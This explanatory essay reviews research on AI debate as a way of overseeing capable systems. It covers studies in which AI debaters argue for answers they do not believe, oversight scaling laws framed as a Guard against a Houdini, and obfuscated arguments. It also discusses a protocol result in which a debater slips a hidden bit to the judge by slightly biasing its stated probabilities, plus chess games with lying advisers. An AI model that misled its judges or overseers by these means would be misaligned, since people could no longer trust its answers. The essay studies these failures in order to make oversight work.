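Khan and colleagues had debaters swap sides to compare them fairly, because some answers are easier to defend than others. Swapping separates a debater's skill from the advantage of the side, but they still needed the answer key to separate the effect of truth from that of anything else that makes a side easy to defend, such as familiarity or agreement with what the judge already thinks. Suppose being true adds 100 points to one side, but sounding more natural adds 150 to the false side. Between equal debaters, the false side then wins 57%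 of the time. Someone without the key would see its steady 50-point advantage and could easily take it for the true side.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that one side can have a large advantage on questions that have no answer key. They used 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models debated each question, and a weaker model judged. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge's 24 verdicts on each question agreed 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters and the sides they defended kept changing. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. Some of the agreement may be reasonable, because most people would expect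 a good judge to be consistent on questions such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have.

The study also tested another kind of lying, arguing for something the debater doesn't believe. Carro and colleagues first asked each model every question several times, reworded the questions, and kept only those on which the models' answers stayed the same. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own view than when they argued against it. Carro and colleagues take this to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

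Another possible explanation is that the judge tended to share the debaters' views, though the study didn't measure the judge's beliefs. A model defending its own view would then usually be defending the judge's view too, and would win more often even if sincerity made no difference. The arguments for the debaters' own beliefs don't seem to have been better. When another model compared individual arguments without being told what the debaters believed, it rated the ones against the debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant.

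The debaters also adapted to their judge. When Carro and colleagues described a judge likely to disagree with the models and then let them choose a side, the models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when given no description. Debaters also choose their own answers in the original debate game, so a debater that knows its judge may pick the answer that will appeal most to that judge before the argument starts.

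### Ratings for judges and debaters

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how these contests change as the systems become more capable. It treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", who tries to catch misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", who tries to get away with it. In debate, both debaters are Houdinis, and the judge is the Guard, who wins by picking the correct answer. Each model therefore has one rating for judging and another for debating.

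Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. For a model with general rating g, they fitted a curve in three parts:

- below some level g₁, the model's rating in the game stays flat at E₁
- between g₁ and a higher level g₂, it rises in a straight line, E₁ + α(g − g₁)
- above g₂, it is flat again

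The slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general ability. The game Counting to 21 shows why the curve should flatten at both ends. When Engels and colleagues asked models to write programs that play it, the weakest models' programs played badly, and once models were good enough to find the winning pattern, extra ability didn't help. The researchers used a simpler curve for games where the data didn't show both flat parts.

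For debate, Engels and colleagues tested 13 models over three rounds of argument, with 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, which is designed to catch common falsehoods, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Two other datasets gave similar results, and on the fourth both ratings were mostly flat. They find this promising because it suggests that a capable judge can stay effective against very persuasive debaters.

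We would expect a flat line for debaters if b is constant, because the two debaters improve together and their skills cancel. But a flat line doesn't fit well with the growing b that Khan and colleagues found. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* falls in between, since stronger debaters made judges only modestly more accurate. With 20 questions per dataset, Engels and colleagues could have missed a modest effect.

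They also estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points more capable than the first trusted one. This can be done in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so they multiply the chances of success at each step and choose the number of steps that makes the product largest. The result for debate is 51.7%, which looks far better than the 13.5% for the party game Mafia, the 10.0% for spotting backdoors hidden in code, or the 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt.

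However, a judge who tosses a coin is right in 50% of debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the other three games. A success rate of 51.7% equals an advantage of 12 rating points. That rate is also an extrapolation. It is the estimate for a 400-point gap, but the general ratings of the models in the debate experiment covered a range of only 274 points, so it assumes that the straight lines continue.

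### Speaking order, gambling and cycles

Go gives White extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second, and move order can affect debates too. In the 2018 digit experiment, with six pixels and a liar that hadn't committed to one false digit, the honest program won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. In Elo terms, telling the truth gave an advantage of about 190 points, plus about 65 for moving second or minus about 65 for moving first.

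Carro and colleagues found a similar effect in debates between language models. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker well beyond chance in all but one pairing of models. The second speaker sees the opponent's latest argument before replying and makes the final statement, which nobody can answer.

Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters speak simultaneously, though this may make the game noisier or harder to learn. They also suggest holding each debate twice with the order reversed, which doubles what the judge has to read. Their third option, an equivalent of komi, would require judges to give graded scores, and Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to ask for them.

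Komi also has the wrong purpose for debate. It makes the starting position roughly even so that the result reflects the players' skill, but in debate, skill should cancel out and leave the advantage of the true answer. Any compensation must therefore depend only on speaking order. Adjusting the scores until each *answer* won half the time would remove b as well.

A second complication is that a losing player has a reason to gamble. Suppose a Go player who continues calmly can expect to lose by 10 points, give or take 5 (one standard deviation), and so has about a 2% chance of winning. Starting a large fight might double the expected loss to 20 points, give or take 20, but raise the chance of winning to 16%.

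If b is positive, the liar is the underdog against an equally skilled opponent and so has more reason to gamble. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give Alice a score between −1 and 1 and Bob the opposite score. Suppose Alice can either argue carefully and lose narrowly, scoring −0.2, or invent a statistic. The invented statistic succeeds 30% of the time, scoring 0.5, but otherwise Bob exposes it and she scores −1. If only winning counts, she should invent the statistic. With graded scores, inventing it gives her −0.55 on average, so she should argue carefully. Graded scores make the judge's task harder, because the judge must tell a narrow loss from a heavy one. They could also discourage some useful risks, since a debater who is behind may look for a subtle argument that turns out to be important.

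Ratings have a further weakness, which is that they assume strength adds up. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, A should beat C 91% of the time. Real contests can go in circles instead. Imagine three debaters with a strict word limit:

- A is honest and checks every claim its opponent makes.
- B lies.
- C is honest but checks nothing, and uses all its words for its own case.

A, an honest debater, beats B, a liar, by exposing B's lies. B beats C, an honest debater who never challenges the lies. C beats A because A spends so many words checking claims that it has little room for its own case. If the winner of each pairing wins 76% of the time, all three debaters have the same average result and therefore the same Elo rating. The ratings would predict an even contest for every pair, and the liar would look as strong as the honest debaters.

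A similar cycle could occur during training. Irving and colleagues describe two debaters who both learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to catch, forget how to point them out. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this. The first version of AlphaGo used such a pool and later versions worked without one, but Irving and colleagues know of no theory that explains why self-play should converge reliably.

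In games, researchers can check ratings against something outside the pool of players. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) warns that any bias in the set of matches used to calculate Elo ratings also biases the ratings. To check for this, the researchers recalculated the ratings of their AlphaZero programs using only matches that involved solvers, programs that compute good moves directly. Ratings rose with model size at almost the same rate as before. Nobody has a solver for debates about open questions, so debaters could all share a weakness that would never show in their ratings.

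### Whether zero-sum games produce shared knowledge

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Perry asked whether there was a gap between training systems to say what is good and useful and having them do it. Irving answered with an analogy to Go. Each game is zero-sum, but Go players collectively are working together to find the best moves, and both opponents in a game contribute. Each debate likewise has a winner and a loser, he said, while the process as a whole can find the best answers.

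This is a good reply to the worry that people can't learn anything from a contest in which each side only wants to win, since Go players clearly do. But Irving defines the best moves in Go as those that most help a player win, so players who discover what wins have found the best moves. Debaters who discover what wins have learned which answers and arguments persuade the judge, but whether those answers are true still depends on b and on how appealing the false answers are.

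Irving also suggests that a trained system could play 1,000 debates on one question to get a more accurate answer, as a Go program might play 1,000 games from one position. In the model, if the true answer has an overall advantage of 50 points, after allowing for everything that makes either side appealing, it wins 57% of single debates between equal opponents, a majority of 101 debates about 93% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. If the false answer has that advantage instead, it wins at the same rates. Repetition averages out luck and lapses by the debaters, but not a misconception that the judge brings to every debate.

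Irving concluded that the result is a system with the right values if the system plays the game well and if the best way to play is to tell the truth. He called these conditions "large assumptions".

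## Whether the opponent can find the refutation

A refutation doesn't help the judge if the opponent never finds it. The proofs about optimal debate avoid this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited ability. A trained system finds only the replies its training has prepared it to find, so whether it finds the refutation depends on how self-play works and what it misses.

### Learning from games against a copy

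DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without studying any human games. AlphaZero then used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, also learns this way, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. A neural network's two main outputs for each position are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program uses both to search through promising continuations before it moves. After playing games against itself, the program adjusts the network so that the move probabilities imitate the moves the search preferred and the estimate predicts who won.

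The search and the network improve each other. If the network gives a move only a 5% probability but the search finds that it wins, training raises that probability, and later searches can start from the better estimate. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that search mattered for making AlphaGo's training work, as well as for its strength in matches.

Irving and colleagues saw another advantage in training debaters like this. Besides keeping Alice and Bob equally strong, it raises the difficulty automatically. At first Alice only has to beat an opponent who argues at random, but as she improves, Bob has to improve too.

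Irving also gave the interviewer a mathematical reason for hope. If a two-player zero-sum game is small enough to write out as a table, an efficient algorithm can find its Nash equilibrium. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for games in general, where there may be more players or interests that partly overlap. But a debate is too large to write out as a table. Some idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium, but the forms used in practice have no such guarantee.

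The cycle in which honest debaters forget how to catch lies could start just because checking an honest opponent wastes effort. Suppose a lie raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points if the opponent doesn't check it, and lowers that chance by 40 if the opponent does. Checking an honest statement uses up words and lowers the checker's chance by 5 points.

When everyone is honest, debaters do better by not checking. When nobody checks, they do better by lying, and once lies are common, they do better by checking again. The only equilibrium in this example is a mixture in which each debater lies about 8% of the time and checks about 31% of the time. Self-play might circle around that mixture without ever settling. Lying disappears only if checking takes no effort, so the hope that debaters tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium depends on how much effort it takes to look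 for a lie.

### What KataGo's self-play missed

Go seems well suited to finding every important refutation through self-play, because the rules determine who won, both sides are equally strong, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by training an adversary program to beat one fixed version of KataGo.

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. While choosing its moves, it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it couldn't see the numbers inside it. It started from random play against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions once it was winning often enough. Unlike in self-play, its opponent never learned from the games.

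The first adversary exploited the computer scoring rules KataGo played under, which count every stone left on the board as alive. It secured a corner and left stray stones in the area KataGo controlled, which human players would normally have agreed were dead. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with much of KataGo's area not counted. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

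They then trained another adversary against the repaired program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. Often that estimate fell sharply only one move before the capture.

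The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to an advantage of about 620 points by the Elo formula. KataGo beats professionals, yet human amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that such cycles should become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger, but KataGo was part of one even though it was far above human level.

People could use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online Go server. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players later used the same idea against several other leading programs.

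The refutation was simple enough for a person to learn, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used it since KataGo's release in 2019, even though many professionals and enthusiasts practised with the program. KataGo's self-play also missed it, although the opponent was equally strong and was also playing to win. That opponent was a copy of KataGo with the same blind spot, so it would also have rated the ring safe. Two copies of a debater could similarly share a false belief that neither would attack.

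The experiment also gives some reason for hope, because a separately trained opponent found the weakness with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Researchers could train opponents against a fixed debater in the same way. But Wang and colleagues knew that their attack had worked because the rules of Go determine who wins. If a new debater suddenly beats an old one 97% of the time before a human judge, it may have found a real flaw in the old one's arguments or a way to fool the judge.

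### Attempts to train the weakness away

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. KataGo soon defended well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and tried two more defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they trained a strong Go program based on a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from the usual convolutional network. They did this because KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns to judge from nearby stones whether a group is safe, and that this method fails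 for large rings.

New versions of the ring attack worked against all three defences. The December 2023 result with more search comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no special training | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
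| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers most of the time. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them, so Tseng and colleagues think faster ways of finding attacks might eventually produce a much safer program.

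What the program learned about one ring didn't carry over well to another. The attacks differed in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which hardly affects how a person should defend. One new attack didn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones in a sequence that relied on capturing one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version searching 512 positions per move, even though KataGo had trained under that rule and its network received a list of the moves the rule made illegal.

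Since the new type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program whose only opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way may have little reason to explore unusual positions. Irving and colleagues wanted matched debaters so that neither could overpower the other, but matching them may also help a shared mistake survive. Training against varied opponents might help, though Tseng and colleagues didn't test this.

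The newest KataGo version in these experiments dates from May 2024. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of a later one, so it is unclear whether the KataGo of 2026 still has the weakness. It remains very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in a match where he started with two extra stones. He lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move and won the third by 11.5 points, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reported that he won the second by 4.5 points after 290 moves. The researcher who knew the ring attack, by contrast, had been able to give an earlier version nine extra stones.

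### More replies than anyone can try

Chess and Go at least have short lists of legal moves. White has 20 first moves in chess, and a player in the middle of a game typically has 30 to 40. In Go there are 361 points for the first stone, and about 260 are still empty after 100 moves if neither side has captured much. A computer can quickly check every move and every reply to it at those stages, which comes to about 1,200 positions in chess and 68,000 in Go.

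Unlike chess and Go, debate has no list of legal moves. If a debater writes a 20-word sentence and has only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences. Most would repeat each other, but even if only one in a trillion made a new point, the debater would have 100 million points to choose from on a single turn.

Irving told the Future of Life Institute that debaters' freedom to make any statement is an advantage. He compared debate with amplification, a related method in which a person breaks a question into perhaps two to ten smaller ones. A debater can go straight to the point that matters, even if the judge would never have thought to ask about it, so a few turns can cover a lot. But in the same interview, he said that machine learning is good at zero-sum games when the number of options isn't too high. The freedom to say anything makes short debates powerful in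 theory, but it also gives debaters more options, which makes it harder to learn to play well.

In the black swan example, Alice can defend her false claim that no black swans exist by saying that Bob would point to one if it did. If there is only one and Bob can't find it, her claim stands. She may not even be lying, because if she is a copy of Bob, she is no better at finding swans than he is.

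How much the judge should infer from Bob's silence depends on how well Bob can search. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that a black swan is as likely to exist as not. If Bob would find a black swan 90% of the time when one exists, his silence should lower the judge's estimate from 50% to 9%. If he would find it only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 49%. The judge sees the same silence in both cases and may have no good way to tell how thorough Bob's search was.

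In the theorem about optimal debate, Bob can name a black swan whenever one exists. Alice can claim in a few words that no swan is black, leaving Bob to do all the searching for a counterexample. If she instead falsely claimed that a black swan existed, Bob could ask her to produce it.

Alice could also make a more careful claim, such as that nobody has found a black swan yet. Irving and colleagues point out that if judges accept such admissions of ignorance too easily, debaters will never answer anything, and people will notice. People may not notice the opposite mistake, in which Alice should have admitted ignorance but Bob couldn't show that she should have.

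### One wrong step in 100

Bob can lose because he doesn't know whether the black swan exists, but he can also lose when he knows for certain that Alice is wrong. In 2020, after running debates between people about physics problems, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", which are long and known to contain an error that neither debater can locate.

Suppose Alice gives a 100-step argument for a conclusion that Bob knows is false. One step is wrong, but all the steps look equally plausible, and Bob has time to check only five of them properly. He has a 5% chance of finding the error. If Alice stretches the argument to 1,000 steps, his chance falls to 0.5%. Writing plausible steps may take her much less effort than checking them takes him.

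Splitting the argument up, as in the prime-counting debate, doesn't help if Bob has to guess which part is wrong. Suppose Alice arranges her 100 steps in ten groups of ten, and Bob has to name the bad group and then the bad step within it. If he guesses, he has one chance in ten each time, so he loses 99% of these debates even though he is right about the conclusion.

An honest Bob who can't find the error could truthfully tell the judge that there must be one somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. The judge must then either reject every long argument or ignore the complaint and accept obfuscated ones. Irving and colleagues discuss a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the critic must name the first mistake, such as a particular lemma on page 1729. This stops a dishonest critic from disputing one line after another, but it also leaves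 an honest critic who can't find the mistake unable to challenge the proof.

The player who is right has an easier task in Go because he doesn't need to diagnose his opponent's error. If Alice falsely claims to have a winning position, Bob can beat her without explaining which of her moves was bad, though he still needs to find good replies, which KataGo failed to do.

Looking inside Alice might not solve the problem either. Irving and colleagues suggest showing each debater the other's activations, the numbers its network computed during earlier turns. They expect this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Irving also hoped that better tools for interpreting networks would let Bob point to a thought of Alice's that contradicts her words, though he said this was far from solved. Such tools could reveal that Alice doesn't believe her conclusion. But if she assembled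 the argument from plausible pieces without knowing which one is false, her network may contain nothing that marks the bad step.

### Protocols that help the honest debater

Theorists have tried to design debates in which honesty doesn't take so much more work than lying. In the theorem about PSPACE, the honest debater may need unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2024 to reduce the honest debater's work to roughly that of carrying out the disputed procedure. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue give a version in which the procedure can include questions that need human judgment.

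Both debaters start with the same written procedure, and Alice claims that it will probably end in "yes". At each step she states the probability that the next result is 1 rather than 0. Each debater then supplies a random number, and the two numbers together decide the result. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, they add up to 1.3, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.3. If Alice said the probability was 0.4, the result is 1, because 0.3 is below 0.4. Alice therefore can't choose 100 heads in a row, the trick that defeated the simpler protocol for random processes.

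Bob estimates each probability himself by running the step many times. If Alice's number looks wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge tests that one step. He can find a serious error because he knows exactly which procedure Alice has to follow and can repeat it enough times, whereas in an obfuscated argument Alice designs the steps herself.

The guarantee thus assumes that some procedure leads to the right answer and is short enough for the debaters to run. It also assumes that small errors in human judgment have limited effects. For some number K, an error of one percentage point in each judgment must change the probability of the final answer by at most K points. If the answer is "yes" only when 100 judgments all come out right, and each is almost certain to, K is about 100.

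The number of samples the judge needs to test a single disputed step grows with the square of K. With the constants that Holland and colleagues use, it is about 20 million when K is 1 and 200 billion when K is 100. When the step is a question for a human, each sample is a separate human answer. Proofs like this often use constants larger than necessary, and the number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. But because it grows so quickly with K, the protocol suits questions that don't depend on many delicate judgments.

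Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low.

In the 100-step example, Bob can give every step a 99% chance of being right. If he treats the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are right is 37%, so he can doubt the conclusion without finding the error. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, which protected her before, but now it means she has no good way to show that any particular number is wrong.

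According to Holland and colleagues, the guarantee lets an honest debater win with computing power comparable to a dishonest opponent's, under "stability assumptions". Roughly, the conclusion must not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities. A chain of 100 steps that must all be true doesn't meet this condition. If each step has a probability of 99.9% instead of 99%, the chance that they are all true rises from 37% to 90%, and few people could reliably tell 99% from 99.9%. An honest debater therefore needs a sturdier argument, perhaps one with several independent lines of support. The protocol of Li and colleagues has a similar requirement, and some true claims may have no argument that meets it.

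### When there is nothing false to refute

It doesn't matter which of two winning moves a Go player chooses, because the result is the same. A debater's choice between two good arguments can matter, because the judge will read the chosen argument and may draw other conclusions from it. Holland and colleagues study how a debater could use this choice for its own purposes.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly says it is, but she also wants the judge to think neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can choose evidence that proves the bridge unsafe and also hints at neglect. Bob can't refute the evidence because it is true, and the judge reaches the right verdict on the question asked.

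Holland and colleagues prove that something similar can happen in doubly-efficient debate. Alice estimates each probability honestly, then shifts it slightly up or down depending on a hidden bit. With K equal to 1, she can shift every number by up to about 0.04 percentage points without losing much. If the procedure would answer "yes" 90% of the time, she still wins between 88.7% and 91.3% of debates. The results of the steps gradually reveal the hidden bit.

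The amount revealed grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift. With a shift this small, revealing most of the bit would typically take on the order of millions of steps, so this exact method matters little in a short debate. Debaters using ordinary language can use much cruder methods, such as choosing which photographs of the bridge to discuss.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent errors as well as single numbers. Because honest errors tend to cancel out, the average exposes errors that all lean the same way. Averaging over 256 steps is enough to catch the 0.04-point shift. Under the new rule, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts her numbers this much wins at most one debate in 150. The judge has to examine more steps. Holland and colleagues also say that the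 rule limits this strategy but doesn't guarantee that the debate reveals nothing else.

Arguments about bridges have no numerical errors to average, so Bob would have to notice that Alice's true statements all favour one side and then persuade the judge that this is misleading. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to penalise misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered.

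## Chess judged by argument instead of by playing on

A novice judging Go or chess can wait for the players to finish the game. Researchers can also use chess to test a judge who doesn't see the rest of the game. A weaker player chooses a move after hearing stronger players discuss the options, and an engine, a program that plays far better than any person, can then show who was right.

### Two games with lying advisers

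In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, proposed on Facebook that a chess player get advice from three stronger players, two of them liars, to see whether the player's results would improve. He wanted to know whether people could get AI systems to solve the problem of AI safety even if they couldn't trust those systems. Zane, a member of the forum LessWrong, organised two such games and described the first in *Deception Chess* (2023).

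The test needs an opponent who reliably beats the advised player, and advisers who reliably beat the opponent, so that the advised player needs good advice to win. Zane couldn't quite arrange this. In the first game, the advised player, Alex, had a rating of roughly 800–900, and the advisers were rated 1500–1600. The opponent was Komodo 12, a Chess.com computer player that Zane estimated at 1200–1300. If these estimates are right, the Elo formula gives an expected score of 5–15% for Alex without help and 76–91% for an adviser.

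Zane was the honest adviser, and Aphyer and Adam Yedidia were the liars. All four talked in one chat group, and the game took about two and a half of the three hours allowed. The liars began with good advice to gain Alex's trust. Alex, playing White, first made a big mistake on move 17, when Adam suggested pushing a pawn and met little opposition.

On move 21 Aphyer, the dishonest adviser, thought the best move was clearly to bring the queen to the middle of the board, and Zane, the honest adviser, also favoured it. Aphyer therefore argued against it, saying that the queen might get trapped there and that Zane was probably plotting. Alex believed him and chose a more cautious move. Engine analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a mistake.

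On move 30 Zane recommended a sacrifice that would have led to a simple winning endgame. Everyone else found it suspicious, and Alex played something else. He still won easily, because the computer had just given away a pawn and then made another simple mistake. Afterward he gave a 70% probability that Aphyer was the honest adviser.

Alex said he had concentrated on judging the moves and had not tried to test the advisers. He found it much easier to judge a suggested move than to think of a good one, as Leike's principle would predict. But debate training needs a verdict on the debaters. If Alex's verdict had been the training signal, it would have rewarded Aphyer, who planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray Alex later. Aphyer thought he could probably have sabotaged Alex if the computer had held out for another 15 moves.

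Adam had less success. Late in the game he kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was terrible. An honest adviser wouldn't back down just because two likely liars disagreed, so Adam felt he couldn't either without a concrete refutation. Having to stay consistent can make lying harder, as it did in the 2018 digit experiment.

The second game had a wider skill gap. Max Thibodeaux was new to chess, and his three advisers had Chess.com ratings of about 1900. His opponent, Komodo 10, had an official rating of 1400, which Zane considered somewhat inflated. Conor Bekaert was the honest adviser, and Blake Young and Henri Lemoine were the liars.

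On move 17 Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed the liars. On move 22 Blake told Max to take a rook with his knight. Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder, but the group was short of time and Max took the rook at once. White then captured Max's queen, which is worth far more than a rook, and went on to win.

The refutation was only one move long, so a beginner could have checked it in a minute. Zane mainly blamed the lack of time, although the game used only a little over two of its three hours. Longer arguments were harder to have at all, because the advisers could rarely discuss more than one or two moves ahead with Max. They argued about general strategy instead, and there Conor found his advice harder to justify than the liars found theirs.

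After losing, Max said he was sure Blake had been lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he correctly named Henri with 90% confidence. Alex, by contrast, had won while trusting the wrong adviser.

Two games are too few to estimate how often such players succeed. With one win and one loss, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 99%. Neither player played a comparison game without advice, and the first opponent lost mostly through their own mistakes.

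### Whether confusion about notation spoils the test

Max also had trouble with chess notation. On his second move he moved a bishop when the advisers were suggesting something else, probably because he misunderstood them, and on move 15 he pushed the wrong pawn. Zane listed this confusion and the short time limit as confounders, which make the result harder to interpret.

One commenter on LessWrong objected that a person who relies on AI advisers for safety research will also be confused, short of time and unsure of the rules. Preventing the person's errors is part of the advisers' job, so it should be part of the test. It is also useful to know if an honest adviser is afraid to say "let's take a pause to discuss notation" because it might look like a trick.

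Another commenter replied that a beginner who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even if every adviser were honest, and that nobody would give a hard programming task to a grandmother who had never written code, however good her advisers. The first commenter answered that people today may understand the safety of superintelligent systems about as well as that grandmother understands programming. Zane thought the confusion was unrealistic in another way, since people may not know how to reach their goal but do know what it is.

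A control game with three honest advisers would help show whether lies cause the beginners' losses. If beginners lose just as often with honest advisers, the lies aren't the cause. The losses would still be evidence about whether an ignorant supervisor can get useful work out of AI systems, but not about the refutation asymmetry.

### Written debates about single moves

In *AI debate* (November 2023), Richard Willis dispensed with play and presented two chess positions, each with a pair of imaginary AI advisers who recommended different moves. One adviser in each pair was truthful and the other deceptive, and Willis wrote the arguments for both.

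In the first position, adviser A correctly recommended a queen move, while B recommended exchanging queens. Each replied to the other. A's last reply contained a sequence of 18 moves, counting both sides, after which A accused B of relying on a complex line to obscure matters.

Readers couldn't follow these sequences. One, rated about 1450 on Chess.com, first favoured A's move but switched to B because A's analysis was impossible to check. This reader couldn't rule out hidden traps in sequences of three or more moves. A had also overlooked a strong reply that the reader had already seen. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) likewise concludes that engines often recommend sequences that are too hard for most players to follow.

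Three of the five readers who posted a preference, including the two strongest players, chose B's weaker move. One of the other two favoured A's move because it looked less like something a human would play, which is a clue about how Willis chose the position rather than about the argument.

This debate isn't a good test of lying, because the two moves were close in strength and both left Black ahead. The truthful adviser's arguments could also be no better than Willis's own. The strongest reader called one of A's arguments "total nonsense", and Willis replied that he really believed it.

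The second position had a clearer answer. Adviser C wanted White to defend a pawn with a quiet move, and D wanted a more aggressive pawn advance. Readers could question both advisers, but the advisers couldn't respond to each other. The reader rated 1450 asked several questions and bluffed by claiming to distrust both advisers and asking them to compare two other moves. This reader ended up 75% confident in D and chose D's move.

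D was the liar. Engines measure an advantage in pawns, so +2 means White is ahead by the equivalent of about two pawns. C's move kept the evaluation at +2, while D's changed it to −2. Both moves from the bluff would have led to an even position, so this reader would have done better ignoring both advisers.

D had shown a sequence in which Black takes a pawn and White then wins material. The sequence works but leaves Black with the better position, so a correct count of the remaining pieces, which Leike's chess spectators can make, supported the lie. The reader saw the extra material and didn't question the line further. Even after checking it with an engine and looking six moves ahead, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning.

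C never got the chance to attack this argument, because the reader asked C about a different reply by Black. C had come close to the refutation in another answer, saying that nearly the same sequence won material but left Black slightly better. A debater who was free to reply would have had a strong reason to say the same about D's move. Willis agreed that asking C would have exposed the disagreement, but he didn't know whom the reader would then have believed.

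Willis concluded that arguing over long sequences of moves doesn't settle anything, because so many other continuations are possible. He also saw that general principles wouldn't help, since both sides can probably appeal to them equally well. In an actual game, the players would have to commit to one continuation at a time until somebody won.

### Advisers of unknown loyalty

An earlier proposal would have tested the same thing on a larger scale. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) suggested training chess "oracles", programs that can only give advice. A player gets one oracle, trained to make the player either win or lose. The player knows how likely each kind is, but not which kind they have.

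Suppose that following a friendly oracle raises the player's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and following a hostile one lowers it by 30. Always following the advice then helps on average only if the oracle is more than 60% likely to be friendly. If the player can reject half of the hostile advice without rejecting any good advice, the threshold falls to 43%. Miller and colleagues wanted to measure this threshold. A threshold of 40%, below which players do best to ignore the oracle, would be worse news than one of 20%.

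They planned to train four programs: a player, an opponent and the two oracles. The player would choose a move before receiving the advice, then keep it or switch to one the oracle suggested, which would show whether the advice influenced its choice. They would train the opponent separately, without giving it any information about the oracles. Human players could replace the player program later.

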